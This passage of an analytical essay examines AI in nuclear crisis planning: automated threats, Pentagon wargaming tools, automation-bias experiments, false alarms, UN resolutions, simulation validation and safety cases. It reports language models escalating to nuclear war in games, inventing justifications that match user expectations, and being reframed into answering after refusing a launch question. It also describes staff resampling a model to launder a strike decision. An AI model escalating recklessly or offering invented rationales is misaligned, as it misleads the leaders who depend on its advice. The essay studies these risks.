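Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with British citizens and members of Parliament. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. The first version did not mention nuclear weapons. In later versions, Putin threatened a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries, and either kept the decision himself or gave it to an AI system. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

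In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the estimated chance of a Russian nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by about 13 points, compared with the threat that Putin controlled. Under the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing his red line, compared with 11 percent under the threat he controlled.

Some of this effect could have come from a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on their support for crossing the red line.

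The 117 members of Parliament put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5 percent on average when Putin kept control and 39.1 percent when the system was automatic, which is not a significant difference. They were still about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

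The theory predicted that automation would work by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the politicians backed down more even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that automation can make a threat more intimidating, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system was switched on. The experiments leave out this difficulty because intelligence agencies did the convincing in the survey's scenario.

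The commitment argument conflicts with the other reasons for storing a decision. Automation makes the threat believable by removing the leader's chance to reconsider, which the leader would need if the system had misread the situation. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and they report that China, France, Britain and the United States have made policy commitments to limit automation in nuclear command.

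### Current planning programmes

The US military is now automating parts of this process. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official predicts AI will transform wargames in the coming years. Three programmes show what this could involve.

In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, a planning system that also uses software from Anduril and Microsoft. The American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would receive it first, according to DefenseScoop (2025). MeriTalk reports that its AI agents simulate war games and refine possible courses of action. Defense One (2025) lists its announced uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and strategic assessment. The Indo-Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in its Pacific Sentry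 exercise that summer, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) runs the GenWar Lab, where AI agents can play advisers and enemy leaders in games with human officials. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) says teams could run hundreds of games in a few days and look for patterns. Another APL tool turns a player's written instructions into a physics-based simulation. APL presents the work as support for expert judgment. It is also building classified versions of its tools, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*.

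SCEPTER, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, comes closest to simulating many options and keeping the winners. Its manager told Breaking Defense (2023) that the "engine" in its full name refers to chess engines. The programme page, DARPA's *SCEPTER*, says the software searches for surprising plans in simplified models of a battle. It runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, so a day of fighting takes about one to nine seconds. A few of the best plans then go to more detailed simulators and human reviewers.

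The detailed check can catch a plan that won only because the simple model left something out, but reviewers never see a good plan that the simple model ranked too low.

The public descriptions of these programmes do not connect them with nuclear options. The official pages for GenWar Lab and SCEPTER do not mention nuclear weapons, and the announced uses of Thunderforge concern regional military planning. This is only weak evidence that no connection exists, since governments keep nuclear planning secret. Scale AI also worked on the nuclear benchmark in which models often contradicted their own answers, but that benchmark tested commercial models and does not show that Thunderforge handles nuclear decisions.

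A tool for conventional war can raise the risk of a nuclear one. It might recommend bombing Red's command posts to win the battle quickly. If Red also uses those posts to control its nuclear weapons, its leaders could take the bombing for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

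## How leaders and staffs use machine advice under time pressure

A president who receives a machine's recommendation sees only what remains after programs and staff officers have condensed the results. Condensing them can change which option looks best. In the invented example of the limited strike, 5 of 100 simulated runs ended in disaster, but the strike still scored slightly better than a blockade (−19.75 against −25). Suppose the planners got that figure by averaging over three versions of Red's leaders:

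| Red's leaders | Strike runs that end in disaster | Average result of the strike | Average result of the blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1% | −8 | −25 |
| Cautious | 3% | −14 | −25 |
| Frightened | 11% | −37 | −25 |

If Red's leaders are frightened, the blockade is clearly better than a limited strike. The analyst who ran the simulation would know this, but she reports only the average because her commander has many options to compare. The commander's briefing ranks the options, and the President hears that the staff recommends a limited strike. Each summary is accurate, but if new intelligence suggests that Red's leaders are frightened, the President can't tell from the briefing that this reverses the advice.

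The President also has little time to ask questions. If the warning takes four of his ten minutes and the options take three, only three remain. The commander can repeat the ranking in that time, but finding the analyst and opening the file would probably take longer. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and can also reject every option on the list. To use that authority well, he needs an alternative he understands and a reason to prefer it. Without these, he may have little practical control over the outcome. A staff that wanted the strike all along could also present it as the computer's finding.

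Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, expects humans to mostly keep the final say over nuclear weapons. He is more concerned that AI advice will influence how leaders frame a problem and which options they notice. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly treats over-reliance within teams of people and machines as the main danger.

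Faster analysis could help if leaders spent the saved time deliberating, but governments may use it to act sooner. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that speakers at a forum on banning nuclear weapons raised this risk. Conventional war provides some evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the Maven Smart System, American software that helps find targets. In the war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. An Army corps had earlier used the system to do with twenty people what took a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake, although most of the 2,000 were not there to raise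 objections.

Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that generated target lists in Gaza, shows how hard it is to establish what human review involves. Rautenbach cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described reviews as short as 20 seconds, in which the operator checked only that the target was male. He notes that their testimony remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites reporting that oversight was extensive until policy changed in October 2023. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important part of each decision when they chose what level of confidence to accept, before operators saw any names.

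### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite mistake to automation bias, means rejecting sound machine advice. The largest security experiment on these mistakes is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

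Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The instructions attributed this opinion to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones.

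Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and each question had two possible answers, so the advice contradicted the first answer only about half the time. If nearly all the changes came in rounds where the advice disagreed, participants switched to the advised answer in almost half of those rounds.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence from a little knowledge. People who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched over 25 percent of the time.

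These rates measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. A more direct measure is the share of changes that corrected an error instead of introducing one. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose with background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. For comparison, they took 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide:

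| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. Cadets made this mistake in only 20 trials, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted estimates do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public). The cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had finished testing as when it had not, while young people in the public sample switched at about the same rate in both cases.

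Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt, because participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Cadets may have taken a military task more seriously than the public did. They also answered three years later, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

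The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44 percent of all trials. About half the advice was correct, so this would mean that cadets kept their first answer after nearly 90 percent of the correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of these trials their first answer probably already matched the AI's. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is about what it would be if they had also included advice that agreed with it. The true rate of algorithm aversion is therefore probably well below 44 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

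Trusting automated systems too much and wrongly rejecting their output have both led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn recount that in 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Crews had become used to relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

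Officers who accept less of a machine's wrong advice can also end up rejecting more of its right advice. Suppose a machine contradicts an officer 100 times and is right 70 times. An officer who always gives way makes 30 mistakes. A more sceptical officer, who accepts half of the right advice and a tenth of the wrong advice, makes 38 (35 from rejecting right advice and 3 from accepting wrong advice). The sceptic has less automation bias but makes more mistakes overall. However, if the advice is to launch nuclear weapons, wrongly accepting it three times would be far worse than wrongly rejecting it 35 times, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide to how much an officer should trust the machine.

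People can also become less careful with a system that has performed well. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Leaders and staffs might therefore be less likely to question a wrong recommendation from a planning tool that had done well in years of exercises.

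None of these participants faced a nuclear crisis, and an aircraft's identity is easier to check than a forecast of Red's behaviour. Rautenbach proposes tests closer to that situation, in which people play the same crisis dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI advice. Such games could show whether the advice changes what players decide and whether they still look for alternatives.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

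On the morning of 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a large Soviet missile attack. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 1981 that test data had entered the live warning system. American officers had, in a sense, been watching a simulated war without knowing it.

Officers checked the alarm against a separate source of information by contacting the sites that ran the warning satellites and radars. These sensors had detected no attack, and within about six minutes the officers had concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the President's emergency command aircraft, without the President aboard. NORAD later moved its software tests to a separate facility, which made the same mix-up less likely.

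In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more alarms. This time, officers had reason to doubt their displays, because the number of missiles kept changing and different headquarters saw different attacks. The sensors again showed nothing. That October, a Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 false alarms over 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. American crews therefore had regular practice in questioning their displays, but a staff that consulted a war game once a decade would not get that practice.

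Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his judgment. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the specialists watching the satellite images could not see a launch. Ground radars confirmed that there were no missiles, but only some minutes after he had made his report. He recalled being far from certain. Much of the story depends on his own recollections. He had no authority to launch anything, and nobody can say how his superiors would have reacted to a different report.

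Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be large was a simple model of the adversary. It could have been wrong, because American planners were adding smaller nuclear options in those years, and a limited strike might have begun with five missiles. The radar check was stronger because it did not depend on American intentions.

All four false alarms were failures of warning systems, and none involved a recommendation from a war game. The officers had to decide whether missiles were in the air, and other sensors could help them do that. A war game's advice depends on predictions about how an adversary will respond, such as "Red will stop if Blue makes a limited strike", which no sensor can check before Blue acts.

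### Advice that sensors cannot check

Probasco and colleagues, who studied AI advice for battlefield commanders, recommend asking what task an AI system was built for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its users will understand the output. All three questions are hard to answer satisfactorily for a simulated nuclear crisis.

A system that works in one setting can fail in another. Probasco and colleagues mention models of shopping and traffic that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model of Red based on its peacetime conduct could also fail once Red's leaders think their country may be destroyed within days.

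The lack of data is an even bigger problem. Weather forecasters have enormous numbers of measurements and a good understanding of the physics, but they can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. People who forecast uprisings have at most a few hundred past cases to learn from, and there are no past nuclear exchanges to learn from. Simulated data help only if the simulation is accurate, and political decisions are hard to simulate accurately.

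Some uncertainty would remain even with much better data. A program might correctly estimate that Red's leaders would back down in 90 percent of similar crises, but the President would still not know whether they would back down in this one.

The wording on the screen can hide where a forecast comes from. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90 percent of the cases with the same warning signs. The second version makes clear that the figure comes from past cases, so readers can ask how many there were. In a nuclear crisis, a version that made the source equally clear would be "Red stopped in 90 percent of our simulated wars". A president who read that would have an obvious reason to ask how the planners had simulated Red.

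Asking a language model to explain its advice may not help, because it can invent a justification that matches what the user expects instead of describing how it produced the answer. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A staff officer who asks for reasons could therefore become more confident in the advice without having checked it. It would be safer to change an assumption and see whether the recommendation changes, but that takes time and access to the simulation.

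Probasco and colleagues would let commanders use these systems, but they recommend limits on when units may use them, qualifications for operators, regular certification of the whole unit, AI safety officers, and records of failures. Most of this has to be done before a crisis. Operator qualifications are hard to apply to presidents, because no one can require a president to pass an exam, and a new president may face a crisis within days of taking office.

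### Rules about who decides

The main rules on AI and nuclear weapons concern human control. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. This principle applies after the president decides, so it does little to control the advice that comes before the decision.

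The text with the widest support is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution does not bind governments.

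The resolution takes note of two national commitments. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy that covers all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" could cover a simulation that recommends a strike. But the policy requires only "human control and involvement", and a government might claim to meet that standard by having an officer read the recommendation and pass it on.

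The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The nine countries that voted against it were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. France, Britain and the United States had already committed themselves to human control, so their votes show that they would not endorse the Assembly's version of the rule, not that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

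The United States also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The American delegation objected that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That objection was to the wider resolution, so it may not explain the vote on nuclear systems.

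Talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use* (2026) reports that all nine of those states had boycotted the parties' conference.

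A government could follow all of these texts and still give a president badly distorted advice. If planners leave "wait for confirmation" out of a simulation, every stored option may be a launch. The government would still be following the rules, because a president would choose among those options and human crews would carry out the order.

The preamble to the General Assembly's resolution comes close to this problem when it expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times. However, the resolution's demands cover command, control and communications systems, which may not include a planning simulation run in peacetime. The preamble also describes automation bias as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, whereas in the experiments it was a mistake by the people who received the advice.

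Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Its signatories agree that personnel who use military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, but this training does not restore an option that planners left out.

A rule for the simulations could require planners to store each option with the alternatives they rejected and the assumptions that would reverse the ranking. In the example of the limited strike, the President would have read that the blockade was better if Red's leaders were frightened. Reading that sentence would take a few seconds, but planners would have to write it before the crisis.

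## Testing a simulation of a war that has never happened

A note to the President on when a blockade beats a limited strike is only as good as the simulation that compared them. The simulation needs two separate tests: verification, which checks whether the code does what its designers intended, and validation, which checks whether their design matches the world closely enough for the decision at hand.

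The kill-probability formula shows the difference between checking a program's arithmetic and checking its assumptions. With a lethal radius of 300 metres and a median miss distance of 250 metres, a correct program gives a kill probability of 0.63. If the programmer had forgotten to square the ratio, it would give 0.56, and anyone with a calculator could find the mistake. But checking every line of the program might not reveal that real silos are weaker than the input value, or that the designers left out fire.

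Verification gets harder as programs grow. In the RAND study *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) imagines a combat simulation built for the Joint Chiefs, with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. New studies keep leading to suggested changes, each change may add a bug, and some of the original programmers have left. Outside experts have to trust the few people who understand the program. Eventually the Pentagon abandons it and starts work on its successor.

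Language models add another difficulty because nobody has specified how they should respond in a crisis. Payne could check that his program caused accidents at the intended rate, but he had no such standard for checking Gemini's decision to start a strategic nuclear war.

### What there is to test against

Validation needs evidence from outside the model. Bankes notes that digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions have been very successful, although they are large programs written with fairly primitive tools. Experiments could check their predictions. He sees no such check for combat models, because "it is not possible to stage World War III several times".

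The historical record contains no nuclear exchange against which to test a simulation. The United States used two nuclear weapons in 1945 against a country that had none. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other since then, including the Soviet Union and China on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, but only with conventional weapons. Even if a nuclear exchange had taken place, it would be a single case, with governments and weapons unlike those in the next crisis.

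Agreement among simulations is a weak substitute for outside evidence, because all the runs of one program share its assumptions. Using many different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors can also have a common source. Suppose 100 models estimate the chance that Red will back down, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average of all 100 would typically be wrong by only 1 point. If half the variance of each error came from something they all share, such as similar training text, the average would still be wrong by about 7 points, about the same as the average of two fully independent models.

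Repeating a prompt can show that a model is sometimes wrong, but not that it is right, because it may give the same wrong answer every time. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, at least four of a model's five answers agreed on only 67 percent of the escalation prompts, so some of those answers must have been wrong.

### Crises, experts, games and parts

Analysts can test a simulation against past crises, but every crisis between nuclear powers has ended without nuclear use. A program that always predicts "no nuclear use" would therefore have a perfect record. Suppose there were 20 comparable crises, each with a 5 percent risk of nuclear use. The chance that all 20 would end without it is 36 percent. Even if the risk were 14 percent in each, that chance would be about 5 percent. The choice between a limited reply and holding fire depended on a risk of about 1 percent, and 20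 crises are far too few to measure a risk that small.

A better test is whether the program predicts the intermediate steps correctly. For example, it could be given only what Washington knew in October 1962 and asked whether the Soviet Union would stop its ships at a blockade, or trade missiles in Cuba for missiles in Turkey. Wrong predictions would show that the program models bargaining between governments poorly. Correct predictions from a language model are harder to interpret, because its training data probably included how the crisis ended. Changing the names may not disguise the crisis, since Payne's cautious young president and unpredictable premier are easy to recognise.

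Expert reviewers can find factual errors and omissions, as they did in Wolfe's game about Svalbard, but their approval shows only that the model fits what experts believe. In September 1962, a simulation in which Moscow kept its missiles out of Cuba would have passed a review by American intelligence. Bankes notes that when nobody can test a model's predictions, people tend to judge it by its completeness, so designers keep adding detail. They also add detail where good methods exist and ignore what is hard to model, much as the planners did when they calculated blast but not fire, and this biases the results.

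Comparing machines with expert human players can show whether they make similar choices in the same game. Lamparth and colleagues found some close matches and some clear differences. But even a perfect match would not show that the machines choose as leaders would in a real crisis, because nobody in a game is responsible for real deaths.

War games played by people have sometimes resembled the war that followed. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, recalling that officers had played the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. This is decent evidence that games prepare people for what may come, but weak evidence that they forecast it, because with so many different games, some were bound to resemble the real war, and nobody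 could have known beforehand which ones. The games also missed what a desperate opponent would do near the end, which is close to what a nuclear planner most needs to know.

The last substitute is to test the parts separately. Compton and colleagues at the US Naval War College recommend this for common engagements such as submarines against mines. Experts there agree on the probabilities before a game, and adjudicators look them up during play. Simulations can also calculate which sensors would detect which ships, since detection is mostly physics.

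The parts of a simulation that are easiest to test are often not the ones that most affect its results. Suppose a limited strike succeeds only if the weapon works and Red then backs down. If the chance that the weapon works is between 0.88 and 0.92, and the chance that Red then backs down is between 0.5 and 0.98, the strike's chance of success is between 0.44 and 0.90. If further tests showed that the weapon's reliability was exactly 0.90, the range would only narrow to between 0.45 and 0.88. Testing the parts also doesn't show whether the designers connected them correctly. A reliable weapon model and a reasonable model of Red's leaders could still produce bad advice if the designers assumed that those leaders would always know which weapon had hit them.

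### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Garry Brewer and Bruce Blair warned about computer simulation of crises in 1979, the year before RAND began to automate both superpowers in its war games. Thirteen years later, Bankes argued that analysts still built models as if the models could predict, even when everyone involved knew that no experiment could confirm the results. He accepted that partial checks reduce the uncertainty. But people use "valid" both for a model that has passed a full test and for one that has passed a few checks, so they can mistake a few checks for proof.

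His alternative was exploratory modelling, which he also presented to operations researchers in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). If no model can be shown to be correct, analysts have no reason to rely on just one. They can run many plausible models and look for conclusions that hold in all of them, or for the conditions in which a plan fails. RAND's work on this approach had begun with its program for playing both superpowers.

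The limited strike and the blockade can serve as an example. The strike was better only if its chance of disaster was below about 6.8 percent. Suppose disaster can come about in two independent ways: Red mistakes the strike for an all-out attack, or the alert that follows causes an accident. Nobody knows either probability, so the analyst tries several values. The table gives the combined chance of disaster and the better option:

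| Chance that Red misreads the strike | Accident risk 0.5% | Accident risk 2% | Accident risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5%, strike | 3.0%, strike | 6.0%, strike |
| 3% | 3.5%, strike | 4.9%, strike | 7.9%, blockade |
| 6% | 6.5%, strike | 7.9%, blockade | 10.7%, blockade |

The strike is better in six of the nine cases, but that count depends on which values the analyst chose to include, so it does not give the strike a two-thirds chance of being the right choice. If she added a row in which Red misreads the strike 10 percent of the time, the blockade would be better in all three new cases and the count would be tied at six each, even though she had learned nothing new about Red.

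The table is useful because it shows where the better option changes. Advisers now know that they need evidence about how Red's officers would interpret a single explosion, and about accidents during an alert. They might also redesign the plan, for example by choosing a target so that nobody could mistake the strike for the start of a larger attack. One weakness of the table is that it gives the blockade the same score in every case, although a blockade can also lead to war. A fuller exploration would vary that score too.

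As with stored answers, there are too many combinations to run them all. Bankes accepts this and expects analysts to use judgment in looking for the critical cases. He also warns against testing only the extreme values. Suppose Red is too weak to start a nuclear war with 20 missiles and feels safe with 500, but with 100 it fears losing them all and is tempted to fire first. An analyst who tested only 20 and 500 would miss the danger at 100.

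The method is therefore better at finding faults in a plan than at showing that the plan is sound. One plausible run in which the plan fails is a reason to investigate, but a thousand successful runs may all omit the same factor. Any argument that the failing run is plausible also needs evidence from outside the model. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which people use to work through an argument but don't treat as evidence for it.

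### Proud Prophet

In the spring and summer of 1983, the Pentagon held Proud Prophet, a war game with human players that exposed a fault of this kind. The game tested several proposals for dealing with the Soviet military build-up, including demonstration nuclear strikes and limited nuclear war. Thomas Schelling helped design it, and more than 200 people used real war plans to play through twelve simulated days over about seven weeks. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took part in secret, partly because Weinberger feared that publicity would distort the players' decisions.

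The Soviet side attacked in Europe. On the fifth day, with NATO's northern line about to collapse, Weinberger authorised 11 nuclear artillery shells, each with a yield below one kiloton. The Soviet forces paused their advance but replied with nuclear artillery of their own. At first both sides kept their strikes near the front, but then they began to hit targets further back with larger weapons. They had a simulated hotline for explaining that their strikes were limited, but the commanders did not trust the messages. By the end, the players had destroyed Paris, London and every major city in Germany and Poland. The strikes would have killed an estimated half a billion people, and radiation and starvation would have killed at least as many again.

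One game can't show how often a limited nuclear war would get out of control. But the proposals for limited strikes depended on the other side recognising and respecting the limits, and Proud Prophet produced a plausible sequence in which that didn't happen. Americans played the Soviet side, Red, following a list of 14 supposed Soviet principles, so they may have been more aggressive than real Soviet leaders. This is a fair objection to Red's half of the escalation, but it is less convincing for Blue's half, because American officials with American plans also kept moving to larger strikes.

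The evidence that Proud Prophet discredited a plan is much stronger than the evidence that it changed policy. Some later accounts credit the game with ending official interest in controlled nuclear escalation and turning Washington towards conventional forces and missile defence. The missile defence claim is hard to accept, because Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, before play began. He had also said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. Limited nuclear options stayed in the American war plans after the game. The game may well have changed Weinberger's mind, since he had authorised the first nuclear shells himself. But the main accounts of its influence date from 2012 and 2024, and officials kept the government's report secret until December 2012, when they released only part of it.

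### Whether machine games tell us about people

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that war games between language models rest on a category error. They see a war game as a way to study human judgment under pressure, not as a search for the best strategy. The players bring professional habits and beliefs that might never come out in an interview, and the discussion afterwards helps show why they acted as they did. In their view, when language models play each other, researchers learn about the models rather than about human judgment. Payne partly agrees, since he calls his subject machine psychology and wants researchers to calibrate the models first.

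The argument is convincing against anyone who cites Payne's games as evidence of what a president would do. It is weaker against other uses of simulations. If governments use language models as advisers, it is worth knowing how those models behave. An exchange model can also compare two basing plans without simulating human judgment. But a language model's answers may depend on how the researcher frames the question. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. His results show how the models play that game, which may differ from how they would advise a government.

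Experiments could test Panda and Reddie's theory that the models escalate because of their training text. Part of the problem, they argue, is that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. If they are right, training on different text might reduce the bias and make the models better substitutes for people, although Panda and Reddie would still want human players.

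They do see a supporting role for AI in these games. They suggest that a language model could write scenarios, check them for contradictions, prepare answers to the players' likely questions, sort the notes afterwards and help players think through an adversary's likely responses. They claim that none of these jobs requires a model to simulate human strategic judgment, but the last one seems to. Deciding which responses are likely is a strategic judgment, and the players may never notice if the model leaves one out.

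Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, makes the boldest case for using such models during a war. He directs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, and the article first appeared in RealClear Defense. Peters would not let AI choose targets or courses of action. He wants a model of Chinese decision-making, with profiles of individual leaders, to estimate how China would respond to American strikes. As an illustration, he imagines that the United States has destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model gives these odds:

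| Chinese response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

A commander would use the odds as one input among several. Peters concludes that if AI can predict such responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

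The condition in that sentence is the difficult part. There have been no comparable strikes on Chinese bases, and even 75 of them without a nuclear attack on Hawaii would only rule out risks above about 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Compton and colleagues warn that exact-looking outputs can make people overconfident when the underlying assumptions are speculative, and a figure of 2 percent is a good example. A commander could get more use out of the same model by asking which assumptions would raise the chance of a nuclear response from 12 to 30 percent.

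*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence research institute RUSI, uses hundreds of simulations to explore American nuclear strategy, including in a crisis over Taiwan in 2030, and says they are not meant as predictions. A language model receives a selection of doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and has to weigh escalation against restraint. The simulations produce distributions of outcomes under varying conditions, but a reader could still mistake "nuclear use in 8 percent of runs" for an 8 percent chance of nuclear war.

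### Asking for a safety case

Matlin, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, call for more safety research on AI in games where players can describe their own moves. Matlin and Riedl have since gone further by asking for an auditable safety case. In engineering, a safety case is a clear and defensible argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the system rather than on its critics.

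One failure that concerns Matlin and Riedl is decision laundering, in which people pass their own choice through a machine so that it looks like a neutral finding. Bankes similarly worried that older models could give self-serving views a "scientific costume". Language models make this easy because their answers vary. Suppose a staff wants a strike, and the model recommends one 30 percent of the time. If the staff asks five times, it has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to strike. It can then show that recommendation to the President without falsifying anything, as long as nobody asks about the other answers.

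To justify using a simulation to choose between the strike and the blockade in a real crisis, a safety case would have to establish at least the following:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Could a developer show it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The code follows its specification | Tests with known answers | Yes for an exchange model, but a language model's judgments have no specification |
| The weapon figures are accurate | Flight tests and laboratory work | Partly |
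| The advice survives rewording and repetition | Many trials | Developers can measure it, but current models often fail |
| Leaders and staffs notice bad advice | Exercises with planted errors | Partly, because no exercise reproduces the fear of a real attack |
| Staffs cannot pass off their own choice as the machine's | Complete records of prompts, options and discarded runs | Yes, if auditors can read them |
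| Red's predicted replies are accurate enough | Past crises, experts and human games | No |

A developer could not make a convincing case for using the simulation to recommend actions in a live crisis, because that would require showing that it accurately predicts what the adversary will do. More modest uses, such as training officers or searching for weaknesses in a plan, do not require accurate predictions, so a developer could make a reasonable case for them. The safety case would then have to include a ban on using the results to choose a strike, and someone would have to enforce that ban in a crisis, when the simulation might be the only analysis available.

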